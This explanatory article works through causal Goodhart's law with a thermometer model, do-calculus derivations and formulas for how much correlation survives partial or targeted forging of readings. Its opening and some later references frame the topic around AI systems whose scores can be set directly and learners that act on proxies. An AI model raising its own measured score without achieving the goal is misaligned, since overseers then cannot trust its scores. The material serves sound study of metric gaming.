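# Why a measurement stops tracking its goal when an agent sets the measurement directly

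## Goals, measurements and the difference between observing and setting

A thermometer reading rises when a room gets warmer, so a high reading is good evidence of a warm room. Holding a lighter to the bulb also raises the reading, but it doesn't warm the room. The same problem is harder to notice with a school's test results, the output of a pollution monitor or the score that an AI system gets for its work, and in those cases somebody often has a reason to change the measurement directly. The measurement and the goal may have moved together for years, but they can stop doing so as soon as someone sets the measurement without going through the goal.

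Economists call the problem Goodhart's law, and writers on AI safety call this form of it causal Goodhart. The mathematics comes from the theory of causal models, which precisely defines the difference between observing a high reading and setting the reading high.

### The thermometer as a causal model

Call the true temperature G, the goal variable: the quantity that someone cares about. Call the reading M, the measurement: a variable that G causes and that people use to learn about G. (A proxy is any variable that someone uses in place of the goal, whether or not the goal causes it.) Suppose that over many rooms the true temperature averages 20 degrees, with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 4. Suppose too that the thermometer adds an error N, which averages 0, has a standard deviation of 3 and is independent of the temperature. Two equations then describe the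 whole arrangement:

G = 20 + U

M = G + N

Here U stands for everything that makes one room warmer or colder than the average.

The squares of the standard deviations of independent quantities add up, so the readings have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5. Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between temperature and reading is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8, which is high for most purposes. If U and N also follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate of the temperature after a reading m is 20 + 0.64 × (m − 20), where 0.64 is 16/25. For a reading of 30, the best estimate is 26.4 degrees. Seeing the reading also reduces the uncertainty about the temperature, from a standard deviation of 4 to 2.4.

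A set of equations like these is a structural causal model. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) gives the general form, in which each variable has one equation that produces its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The matching causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the graph here is G → M. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward, so M is a descendant of G, but not the reverse.

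The equations M = G + N and G = M − N are algebraically equivalent, but they differ as causal models because the right-hand side of a causal equation produces the variable on the left. Wang and colleagues explain that such equations are structural because they also determine what would happen if someone removed or replaced one of them. An ordinary regression of temperature on readings does not provide this information.

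### What it means to set a variable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to show how replacing an equation works. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then forces the flame to low by outside means, regardless of the gas level. The model represents this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaving every other equation alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas stays on high, because the change passes to the flame's effects and not to its causes.

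The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(M = m) for this operation. P(G | M = 30) is the distribution of temperatures among rooms where the thermometer happens to read 30, while P(G | do(M = 30)) is the distribution among rooms where someone has made it read 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notation misleading, since do(M = 30) is an instruction to change the model before calculating anything, not an event that could turn up in the original data.

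The lighter replaces the equation M = G + N with M = 30 and leaves the equation for G unchanged. Rooms with a forced reading of 30 therefore average 20 degrees, the same as rooms in general, while rooms with an undisturbed reading of 30 average 26.4. The next section proves that the reading and the temperature become fully independent when the reading is set this way. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning causal graphs from data, has the same example with a barometer. Pushing the needle towards high pressure doesn't change the weather, so P(weather | do(needle = y)) = P(weather).

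This reasoning assumes that the graph is right and that each equation stays the same when someone interferes with a different variable, a property called autonomy. The graph is wrong if a thermostat controls the heating from this same thermometer, because the reading then affects the later temperature, and the lighter will switch off the radiators and make the room colder. Wang and colleagues warn that autonomy does not always hold in real systems. For example, giving a patient a treatment may change how the patient behaves, or even how the outcome gets measured. Interference can also be partial. A lighter that overwhelms the room's influence replaces all the usual causes of the reading, while a warm hand near the bulb only shifts it, and partial interference needs separate analysis.

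### Where the name comes from

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unattributed first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Other people turned it into a law, and the version most readers now know, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes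 a target, is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Neither wording gives a mechanism, and several different ones fit both. Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The causal one occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it, and someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller.

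The other three need only a sentence each:

- In regressional Goodhart, choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also chooses the cases with the luckiest errors, which is why rooms that read 30 average only 26.4.
- In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.
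- In adversarial Goodhart, people with aims of their own learn which proxy counts and arrange for high values of it to serve those aims, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height.

Garrabrant's test for the causal kind is whether the problem goes away when one picks cases with a high proxy value and changes nothing. Someone who needs a warm room can check the thermometer in each room and take one where it reads 30. This selection works, although the chosen room will tend to be cooler than its thermometer reads. If they instead stay in a cold room and heat the thermometer's bulb until it reads 30, the room is still cold.

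In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) subdivided causal Goodhart by where in the graph the intervention occurs. A regulator, their word for whoever is trying to achieve the goal, may act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on an intermediate variable between them, or on the metric itself. They called the last case metric manipulation and illustrated it with a teacher who changes the grades. Changing the grades teaches students nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, or less useful if the teacher changes only some of them.

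Strictly, heating a thermometer's bulb with a lighter is an example of the intermediate case, because the lighter changes the reading through the bulb. Bending the needle of a dial thermometer would be direct metric manipulation. In a model with only G and M, the two acts are the same, and both stop the reading from depending on the room's temperature. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi use a different classification in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, with three causal structures, one of which is the familiar case of a confounding factor.

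### Mistaken and deliberate interference

An agent might hold a lighter to a thermometer because it wants a warm room and believes that a high reading causes one. Another agent might do the same knowing that the room will stay cold, because it wants the high reading itself, perhaps because somebody pays for it.

Setting a measurement in order to change the thing it measures is a less foolish mistake than some examples suggest, because an agent's past records may contain nothing to prevent it. In a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, imaginary policy-makers restrict the sale of rings to slow population growth. Garrabrant thought that people mostly avoid such errors, found that most examples sounded silly (eating caviar to become rich) and could not think of a good one from AI. But when the relationships are linear and the noise is normal, as in the thermometer example, data on two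 variables fit either causal direction equally well. An agent that had seen only columns of temperatures and readings could not work out from them that heating the bulb is pointless. With some other kinds of noise, the data do contain evidence of the direction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several theorems that show this, each with its own assumptions. The simplest way to find the direction is to move the needle and see whether the weather changes.

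A hidden common cause can lead to the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example in which an imaginary commuter, Cheryl, has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days but can't tell which. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine, and on other days a 10% chance of each. In her records, migraines occur on about 65% of the days with a banana and about 12% of the days without. Giving up bananas would not help her despite this correlation, because if she makes the choice herself, independently of the deficiency, the chance of a migraine is 26% whether she eats one or not.

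Better information corrects this kind of error. Garrabrant recommends checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on the proxy, or else using only selection. Once Cheryl understands the graph, she has no reason to avoid bananas, because avoiding them never got her anything she wanted.

None of this helps with the second agent, who has made no mistake. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who face a published scoring formula, like those lenders use for consumer credit. Each person shifts the figures that go into the formula until a better score is no longer worth the effort or expense. They can do this without any false beliefs about what causes what. Teaching them about causal graphs would not stop them, and might help them find the figure that is easiest to shift.

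Remedies have to work on something other than the agent's beliefs. One option is to make tampering harder or penalize it. Another is to anticipate the distortion and correct for it, as Hennessy and Goodhart do. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret, for instance by not telling employees which figures their evaluation depends on, but doubts this would work against a much more intelligent adversary.

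Manheim and Garrabrant classify the two agents differently. They call it causal Goodhart when a teacher who is also the regulator changes the grades, and adversarial Goodhart when a teacher changes them in response to somebody else's incentives, though they point out that both manipulate the metric in the same way. The motive makes no difference in the equations, since do(M = 30) leaves the average room at 20 degrees whoever does it and why. Nobody can therefore tell from data on temperatures and readings which agent produced them. The agents do respond differently to a second, accurate thermometer that reads 12. The mistaken agent puts the lighter down, while the deliberate one looks for a way to heat the second bulb.

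The person who relies on the measurement may also not want to know that it is being manipulated. According to *Goodhart's law*, authorities that set a target often have an incentive to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

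## The derivation: why a reading that has been set says nothing about the goal

When someone holds a lighter to a thermometer until it reads 30 degrees, the average room temperature stays at 20. This follows from the causal model by a short probability calculation, regardless of who held the lighter or why.

### Deleting one factor

The joint distribution P(G, M) gives the probability of every combination of temperature and reading. It splits into two factors:

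P(G, M) = P(G) × P(M | G)

The factor P(G) describes how temperatures vary from room to room, and it comes from the model's equation G = 20 + U. The factor P(M | G) describes how readings vary among rooms that share a temperature, and it comes from the equation M = G + N.

Setting the reading to 30 replaces the equation for M and leaves the equation for G alone. The factor P(M | G) therefore drops out, and P(G) stays as it was:

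P(G | do(M = 30)) = P(G)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the number 30, so the same is true of any other value.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) calls the general rule truncated factorization. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. Setting a variable removes its factor and puts the set value into the remaining factors. In Pearl's example, the chain Z → X → Y, the product is P(z)P(x | z)P(y | x), and setting X to x₀ leaves P(z)P(y | x₀). Summing over y gives P(z), so Z keeps its old distribution, while the distribution of Y depends on x₀. The temperature corresponds to Z and the reading to X. The rule assumes nothing about the form of the equations or the distribution of the noise, so the result also holds for instruments with nonlinear responses and skewed errors.

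The result depends on which factorization one starts from. The identity P(G, M) = P(M) × P(G | M) is as true as the one above, but removing P(M) from it leaves P(G | M = 30). Under that distribution G averages 26.4, which would imply that the lighter warms the room by 6.4 degrees. This calculation would be right if readings caused temperatures. Only the direction of the arrow in the graph determines which factorization to use, because both are valid in probability theory.

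With normal distributions, the two calculations give these results:

| Reading | Average temperature if observed | Average temperature if set | Chance of a room above 25 degrees if observed | Same chance if set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.6 | 20 | almost 0 | 11% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 11% |
| 30 | 26.4 | 20 | 72% | 11% |

The row for 20 shows that a set reading loses information even when it happens to give the right average. An undisturbed reading of 20 nearly rules out a room above 25 degrees, but a set reading of 20 leaves the chance of such a room at 11%, the same as before the reading.

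### The same result from the do-calculus

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain do() into ordinary probabilities. The third rule gives the conditions under which one may delete a do(). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* (2018) states this rule in two forms.

Both forms depend on d-separation, a test for whether a graph allows two variables to be statistically related. The test checks every path between them, including paths that go against the direction of the arrows. When no other variable has been observed, a path is blocked if two arrows on it meet head to head, as they do at B in A → B ← C. If every path is blocked, the variables are d-separated and therefore independent.

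In the first form, we erase all arrows into M and check whether M and G are then d-separated. If they are, P(G | do(M = m)) = P(G). The thermometer graph has only one arrow, G → M, and erasing it leaves no path between M and G.

The second form adds a variable, I, for the interference. When I is "off", the reading depends on its usual causes. Any other value of I forces the reading to a particular number. The graph becomes G → M ← I, and we don't need to erase any arrows. The two arrows collide at M, so the interference is independent of the temperature, and the rule again lets us remove the do().

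This independence ends once somebody reads the thermometer. Pearl illustrates the effect with two coin tosses, which are independent until we learn that at least one came up tails. Then, if the first is heads, the second must be tails. Similarly, when the thermometer reads 30, a room that feels cold makes it more likely that someone used a lighter. Anyone with separate evidence about the temperature can therefore use the reading to detect tampering, even though it no longer helps them estimate the temperature.

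The third rule also implies that setting the reading M leaves the temperature G unaffected in any graph, however large, where G is not a descendant of M. Once the arrows into M are erased, every path from M begins with an arrow pointing away from it. Such a path either follows the arrows forward all the way to G, which makes G a descendant of M, or passes through a variable where two arrows collide, which blocks it.

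Hidden common causes make no difference either. Suppose sunlight warms the room and also falls directly on the bulb. If the model leaves out the sunlight, the thermometer's error is no longer independent of the temperature, which breaks an assumption of Pearl's factorization rule. The third rule still applies, because forcing the reading removes every influence on it, including the sun's effect through the bulb. M does not appear in G = 20 + U, so replacing the equation for M cannot change any room's temperature.

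### What it means for the correlation to vanish

When someone sets the reading with a lighter, the reading is independent of the temperature, meaning that the distribution of temperatures is the same whichever value they set. The correlation does not necessarily fall from 0.8 to 0. If every thermometer reads 30, the correlation is undefined, because the standard deviation of the readings is 0 and the formula gives 0/0.

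To get a correlation, the set values have to vary. Suppose someone draws a random number for each room, from a normal distribution with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and forces the thermometer to show it. Taken by itself, the list of readings looks just as it did before the interference, and so does the list of temperatures. Only the pairing has changed. The correlation is now 0, the best estimate of the temperature is 20 whatever the thermometer shows, and the typical error of that estimate is 4 degrees instead of 2.4. (In a sample of 100 rooms, chance would still produce a correlation somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.2 most of the time.)

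Independence is stronger than zero correlation, which only rules out a straight-line trend. If very high and very low readings both occurred in warm rooms, the correlation could be 0 and the reading would still be informative about the temperature. Setting the reading at random removes that kind of relationship too.

Experimenters also set a variable at random in a controlled trial, and Pearl notes that such a trial normally measures P(Y | do(X = x)). An experimenter can therefore test the graph by setting the readings at random and measuring the rooms with a second instrument.

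### When setting the reading does change the goal

A thermostat breaks the main condition, which is that no chain of arrows leads from the reading to the goal. Imagine a heating and cooling system that follows the thermometer. For every degree that the reading is above 20, the system cools the room by half a degree over the next hour, and for every degree below 20 it warms the room by the same amount. Drawn with a single temperature, the graph would contain a loop, and truncated factorization does not allow loops. Two temperatures, G₀ now and G₁ an hour later, solve the problem:

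G₁ = G₀ − 0.5 × (M − 20)

Forcing the reading to 30 doesn't change the present temperature, which still averages 20, but an hour later the average is 15. Rooms with an undisturbed reading of 30 average 26.4 now and 21.4 after an hour of cooling. Holding ice to the sensor would warm a room in this building, since forcing the reading to 10 raises the average to 25.

The result also requires that whoever sets the reading chooses it without regard to the temperature. If a caretaker heats the bulb only in the coldest rooms, a high reading becomes evidence that the room is cold. The next section covers this kind of case along with partial interference.

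The tool used to tamper with a reading may also affect the goal. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, point out a tacit assumption that an intervention has no side effects, meaning that it changes other variables only through the variable it sets. Their example is a patient who is forced to take a drug despite religious objections, and who may recover differently from a patient who was merely assigned it. A fan heater pointed at the thermometer has such a side effect because it warms the room as well as raising the reading. The reading still doesn't affect the temperature, but the heater does, so the graph needs an arrow from the heater to G.

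### Where the chain breaks

In a longer chain, it matters which variable someone sets. A thermal scanner at an airport is meant to find infected travellers, and it relies on two links:

infection → body temperature → scanner reading

A fever reducer lowers body temperature, the middle variable, without curing the infection, and the scanner then correctly shows a normal temperature. Truncated factorization removes the factor for body temperature given infection and keeps the factor for the reading given body temperature. The reading is therefore still good evidence of body temperature, but no longer of infection.

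Suppose that a scanner makes no errors and that 100 of 10,000 travellers are infected. Of those 100, 80 have a fever, as do 2% of the other 9,900. Without medicine, the 9,722 travellers who have no fever pass, and 20 of them, or about 1 in 486, are infected. If all 10,000 take a medicine that always brings their temperature down to normal, everyone passes and 1 in 100 is infected, the same rate as if no one had been scanned.

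| What someone changes | How | Is the infection still there? | What a normal reading is still evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection | A drug that cures it | No | A normal body temperature and no infection |
| The body temperature | A fever reducer | Yes | A normal body temperature |
| The reading | Fixing the display at 36.8 degrees | Yes | Neither |

Something like this happened at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The BBC's *Coronavirus*, a news report from January 2020, describes a woman who had flown from Wuhan to France while thermal scanning was in place. She wrote on social media that she had a low fever and a cough just before leaving, took fever-reducing medicine, kept checking her temperature until it came down, and got through without trouble. The Chinese embassy in Paris traced her, said she had taken the medicine, and asked her to contact the medical services.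 The embassy later said she had no fever or cough and needed no further examination. According to The Independent, she said health authorities had told her not to get tested because her symptoms had gone.

So the report is evidence that people can evade the scanner this way, but not that an infected person did. Unlike in the calculation, the woman took the medicine because she had a fever, so her normal reading was not independent of her health, whereas it would be if everyone took the medicine.

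The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. A second thermometer in another part of the room exposes the lighter. A second scanner at the airport would have given the same reading as the first, as the woman's own thermometer did, because her body temperature really was normal. Detecting the infection would have required a measurement that does not depend on body temperature, such as a test for the virus.

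### Other arrangements of goal and proxy

The fever reducer is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's intermediate case. Their shared-cause case works out differently. Suppose a boiler heats both the bedroom and the hallway of a house, the owner cares about the bedroom, and the thermometer hangs in the hallway. Across many houses, the boiler contributes a standard deviation of 4 degrees to both temperatures, and each temperature also varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The correlation between the two is 16/25, or 0.64. Now someone fixes every boiler at a setting that brings both places to an average of 30 degrees. The bedrooms are 10 degrees warmer, as their owners wanted, but the correlation has dropped to 0 because only the independent variation is left. The hallway temperature no longer indicates which houses have the warmest bedrooms.

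The correlation can therefore fall even when the goal is fully achieved. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two correlated tests. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation between the two scores will probably fall. They say the overall outcome need not be worse than before, but they worry that further decisions based on the metric will work less well.

Pearl's kinship terms for positions in a graph are useful for sorting proxies. The thermometer in the room is a child of the goal. The hallway temperature is a sibling, because it shares a parent with the goal. Ice cream sales and violent crime, a familiar example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, are siblings because both rise in hot weather. Shutting every ice cream shop would cut the arrow from the weather to sales and leave the crime rate unchanged. Setting a child or a sibling has no effect on the goal unless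 some other chain of arrows leads from it to the goal.

Setting a parent of the goal does affect the goal. The boiler's output causes the bedroom temperature, so raising the output warms the bedroom. If nothing else influences both, records of undisturbed boilers also correctly predict the effect of turning one up, because the second rule of the do-calculus then lets us replace do(X = x) with the observation X = x. A parent can still be a poor proxy, for instance when the owner turns up the boiler and leaves the windows open, but in that case tampering has not decoupled it from the goal.

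Majka and colleagues include a model that learns from data, which these graphs leave out. Each of their structures has a true goal, a proxy metric and the covariates the model learns from, with hidden variables where needed. They describe ordinary confounding, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. They conclude that a learner that ignores the causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. Their conclusion is about training, while the thermometer result is narrower and applies even when no learning takes place.

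### Selecting cases instead of changing them

The derivation explains why Garrabrant's test works, which is that causal Goodhart disappears when one only selects cases with a high proxy value. Selection narrows the set of rooms but leaves both equations unchanged, so the relevant quantity is P(G | M), not P(G | do(M)).

About 16% of the rooms have readings of 25 or more. Their readings average 27.6 and their temperatures average 24.9. These rooms are cooler than their readings, which is regressional Goodhart, but they are still nearly 5 degrees warmer than the average room. If someone instead heated the thermometer bulbs in randomly chosen rooms until their readings also averaged 27.6, the average temperature of those rooms would still be 20, the same as for all rooms.

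Selection also lowers the correlation, from 0.8 to about 0.51 among rooms that read 25 or more, because their readings vary less. An auditor who found such a drop could not conclude from that alone that somebody had tampered with the readings. A better check is whether the old formula, 20 + 0.64 × (m − 20), still gives the right average temperature for each reading. It does for the selected rooms, but for rooms with forced readings it is wrong by 0.64 degrees for every degree that the set value lies above or below 20.

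*Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the distinction to choosing among algorithms by their results on some test inputs. The choice does not affect how well any algorithm performs, so it cannot cause causal Goodhart. The same goes for hiring from existing applicants or buying one of several houses. But this rules out only causal Goodhart that comes from the chooser's own actions. If some sellers have used lighters to raise the readings in their houses, the house with the highest reading is likely to be one of theirs.

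### More than "correlation is not causation"

A sceptical reader may feel that this restates a lesson from introductory statistics, "correlation does not imply causation". *Goodhart Taxonomy* comes close to agreeing, remarking that people who use the phrase are mostly pointing out that a proposed policy may suffer from causal Goodhart.

However, the slogan is usually a warning that two variables may be correlated without either causing the other. Here the temperature does cause the reading, which is why the instrument was useful. The problem is the direction of causation, which a correlation of 0.8 does not reveal.

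Consider a second model, in which the reading comes first:

M = 20 + V, where V has a standard deviation of 5

G = 20 + 0.64 × (M − 20) + W, where W has a standard deviation of 2.4

If V and W are independent and normal, this model produces the same joint distribution as the thermometer model, so we can't tell the two apart from records alone. But setting M to 30 raises the average of G to 26.4 in this model and leaves it at 20 in the thermometer model. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* describes a standard learning algorithm that acts on a correlated variable as if it were a cause.

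*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that such ambiguity is normal. It distinguishes three layers of questions: what we would see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted otherwise. For almost all causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from one layer do not determine the answers at the next, however much data or computing power we have.

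Pearl similarly concludes from the slogan that behind every causal conclusion there must be some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. We write that assumption down in the graph, which lets us derive definite answers rather than just a warning. For the thermometer, we can derive the whole distribution of temperatures after the interference, and the old records already contain that distribution. For the airport, we can work out what the scanner can still detect and what it cannot.

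The derivation also helps with a disagreement over whether causal Goodhart always involves a mistake. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces all Goodhart problems to a misunderstanding of how the intervention, the target and the measurement are related. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal kind requires no misunderstanding, since the action itself changes the relationship, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. Statistically, Manheim and Garrabrant are right, because the derivation contains no term for anybody's beliefs. But Mateusz counts something as a failure only if the result falls short of what the agent expected and the agent then sees that another action would have been better. That definition more or less guarantees that every failure involves a mistake, and under it a deliberate tamperer who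 gets the reading they wanted has not failed.

The weak point is getting the right graph. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) replies to Garrabrant that checking the causal structure before acting is much harder than it sounds. Even randomised trials do not settle the structure of a complex system unless they cover every combination of factors, and the harm from an error may appear only after a long delay. For example, killing crop-eating birds can look sensible until the pests that the birds also ate begin to multiply. Manheim also calls the problem NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case quickly, but conceded in the comments to not being an expert in computational complexity.

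The difficulty is smaller for most measuring instruments. People build thermometers so that the temperature determines the reading, and they usually know whether the reading also controls a boiler. The causal graph is much less certain for a test score or an economic indicator, because publishing the number can change what teachers, parents or investors do next, and so create a causal path from the measurement back to the goal.

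## Partial interference: how much of the correlation survives

A warm hand near a thermometer bulb raises the reading, but the reading still rises and falls with the room's temperature. The last section's proof doesn't cover this case, because the proof deletes the room's influence on the reading altogether.

Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish two kinds of intervention. A structural intervention alone determines the distribution of a variable, so every other arrow into that variable disappears. In their example, a drug trial uses a coin toss to decide who gets the drug, which removes the influence age normally has on treatment. A parametric intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes but keeps the arrows. If an experimenter gives people an extra $10,000 a year, their incomes still depend on their education and their parents'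 incomes. For the thermometer, a structural intervention replaces P(M | G) with a distribution that doesn't involve G, and a parametric one replaces it with a different P(M | G).

*Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists "hard", "surgical", "ideal" and "independent" as other names for structural interventions, and "soft" and "dependent" as other names for parametric ones.

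An honest experimenter can use the arrows that a parametric intervention leaves in place. In the building whose heating and cooling follow the thermometer, forcing the readings would disable the system, but adding small random shifts to them would not. If rooms end up half a degree cooler for every degree of upward shift, the reading must be affecting the temperature. Eberhardt, in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables*, notes that such a shift qualifies as what economists call an instrumental variable, an outside influence that reaches the outcome only through the variable under study.

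Eberhardt and Scheines describe structural and parametric interventions as opposite ends of a continuum from harder to softer. As the intervention gets harder, the correlation between temperature and reading can fall gradually from 0.8 to 0, stay at 0.8 almost to the hard end, or drop below 0.

### Shifting every reading

Suppose someone tapes an identical heat source to every bulb, so that each reading rises by 5 degrees. Writing M′ for the reading after interference:

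M′ = G + N + 5

The heat sources add 5 degrees to every reading. This doesn't change how the readings vary around their average, so the correlation remains 0.8. But the old rule for estimating the temperature, 20 + 0.64 × (m − 20), now overestimates by an average of 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 degrees at every reading m. Anyone who finds out about the heat sources can restore the rule's accuracy by first subtracting 5 from each reading.

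Blending each reading with a constant also leaves the correlation alone. Give the constant 30 a weight w and the original reading the remaining weight:

M′ = (1 − w) × M + w × 30

At w = 0.9 the readings bunch around 29, with a standard deviation of only half a degree, but the rooms are still in the same order and the correlation is still 0.8, as it is for every weight below 1. At w = 1 every thermometer reads 30 and the correlation is undefined.

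*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (2019) treats hard interventions as a limiting case of soft ones, while *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* maintains that neither kind is more general. The limit needs care because the blended readings approach a constant 30 smoothly, but their correlation with the temperature does not approach a value below 0.8. A real instrument would lose the information sooner because its display has limited precision. At w = 0.99, a thermometer that shows whole degrees would read 30 in almost every room.

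A different way of pushing a variable towards a target does make the correlation decline gradually. Markowetz, Grossmann and Spang (2005), in *Probabilistic Soft Interventions in Conditional Gaussian Networks*, model experiments that partly silence a gene, where the biologist doesn't know exactly how much activity remains. They give the intervention a pushing strength w between zero and infinity, with infinite strength equivalent to do(). For normally distributed variables, the push multiplies the influence of the usual causes by e^(−w), moves the average towards the target, and divides the typical noise variance by w + 1.

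If we apply the central values of their model to the thermometer, the correlation falls to 0.57 at w = 1, 0.30 at w = 2 and 0.13 at w = 3. The room's influence shrinks faster than the noise, whereas in the blend both shrink at the same rate. The correlation therefore depends on the size of the temperature's contribution relative to everything else in the reading.

The relative size of that contribution also falls when the shift varies from room to room. Suppose people hold their hands near the bulbs for different lengths of time, without regard to the temperature:

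M′ = G + N + S

Here S is independent of G and N and has a standard deviation of s. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) defines a soft intervention in a linear model in just this way, as a random shift with its own average and variance. The covariance between temperature and reading (the average product of their deviations from their own averages) is still 16, but the variance of the readings grows from 25 to 25 + s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

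correlation = 16 / (4 × √(25 + s²)) = 4 / √(25 + s²)

With s = 5, the correlation is 4/√50, or 0.57. With s = 20 it is 0.19, and no finite amount of shifting brings it to exactly 0.

If the shifts average zero, the old rule is right on average but gives too much weight to the reading. It predicts 26.4 degrees for a room that reads 30, when such rooms now average 23.2, because the correct slope has halved from 0.64 to 0.32.

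A correlation of 0.57 is also weaker than it may sound. Kennaway (2015) calculates in *When causation does not imply correlation* that if two normal variables have a correlation of 0.5, one can guess correctly from one variable whether the other is above or below its average only 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing correctly 90% of the time requires a correlation of 0.95.

### Overwriting some of the readings

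Suppose someone sets the readings on a minority of thermometers directly, like the teacher in Manheim and Garrabrant who changes only some of the grades. For thermometers, we can calculate how much less useful the readings become.

Let someone pick a share p of the rooms at random and set their readings to one fixed value, which lies d standard deviations from the average reading. In the forged rooms, the reading has nothing to do with the temperature, so the covariance falls from 16 to 16(1 − p). The variance of the readings has two parts. The genuine readings contribute 25(1 − p), and the gap between genuine and forged readings contributes 25p(1 − p)d². Putting these together:

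correlation = 0.8 × √((1 − p) / (1 + p d²))

A forged reading of 30 is two standard deviations above the average, so d = 2. Forging 1% of the readings lowers the correlation to 0.78, forging 10% lowers it to 0.64, and forging half lowers it to 0.33. With 90% forged, the correlation is still 0.12.

The damage depends heavily on the forged value. If a faulty sensor shows 100 degrees in 1% of the rooms, then d = 16 and the correlation falls to 0.42, a larger drop than overwriting 10% of the readings with 30 causes. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is sensitive to a few extreme points, but Spearman's rank correlation is much less so because it uses only the order of the values. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) tests this on a sample of 200 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.2. The rank correlation stayed between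 0.186 and 0.245 wherever the simulation placed two spurious points. For the thermometers, 1% of readings at 100 degrees would lower the rank correlation only from 0.79 to 0.77.

A more careful forger would copy readings from the log of some other building with similar rooms. The forged values then have the usual average and spread, the variance of the readings stays at 25, and only the covariance changes:

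correlation = 0.8 × (1 − p)

This gives a correlation of 0.72 when 10% of the readings are forged, 0.40 when half are, and 0.08 when 90% are. This is the only case in which the correlation falls in proportion to the share of altered readings.

All of this assumes that the forger picks rooms at random. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) makes a similar distinction between contamination, where bad points displace a representative share of the data, and replacement, where an adversary chooses which points to remove. The adversary never needs a larger share of bad points to ruin the estimate, and for rank correlations the share is the same. With the thermometers, choosing which readings to overwrite lowers the correlation further. Overwriting a random 10% of the readings with 20 leaves a correlation of 0.76, while overwriting the most extreme 10%, high and low, with 20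 leaves 0.60.

### When the interference depends on the room

Choosing which readings to alter can also do less damage than altering them at random. Suppose a landlord must keep every flat at 20 degrees or more, and so falsely raises each reading below 20 to exactly 20. This alters half of all readings, but the correlation only falls to about 0.69. (The calculation is 0.8 × 0.5 / √(0.5 − 1/(2π)).) Setting a random half of the readings to 20 would have lowered it to 0.57. The landlord's changes do less damage because they never put a room above one that originally had a higher reading.

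The overall correlation hides the rule's failure in the cold rooms. The raised readings are all the same, so they can't be used to tell a chilly room from a freezing one. Those rooms average 17.4 degrees, but the old rule puts them all at 20. The rule works as well as before in the other half. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for judging proxy metrics in online experiments, checks for this pattern by scoring a proxy partly on how often it gives the wrong signal within particular groups of users, since a high overall correlation can hide such failures. Examiners who raise scores to a pass mark produce the same pattern in real data, which a later section covers.

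In the landlord's case, whether a room's reading is forged depends on the original reading. A caretaker who walks through the building can instead choose rooms by their actual temperature. Suppose the caretaker sets the thermometer to 30 in the coldest tenth of the rooms. The correlation between reading and temperature falls to 0.19, whereas forging a random tenth gives 0.64. Rooms that read 30 now average 13 degrees, but the old rule for estimating temperature from a reading would put them at 26.4.

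The interference can also be a matter of degree. Let an agent add some multiple k of the gap between a target T and the true temperature:

M′ = G + N + k(T − G) = (1 − k)G + N + kT

The temperature's influence on the reading is now 1 − k instead of 1, while the noise is as large as before. The correlation is therefore

correlation = 4(1 − k) / √(16(1 − k)² + 9)

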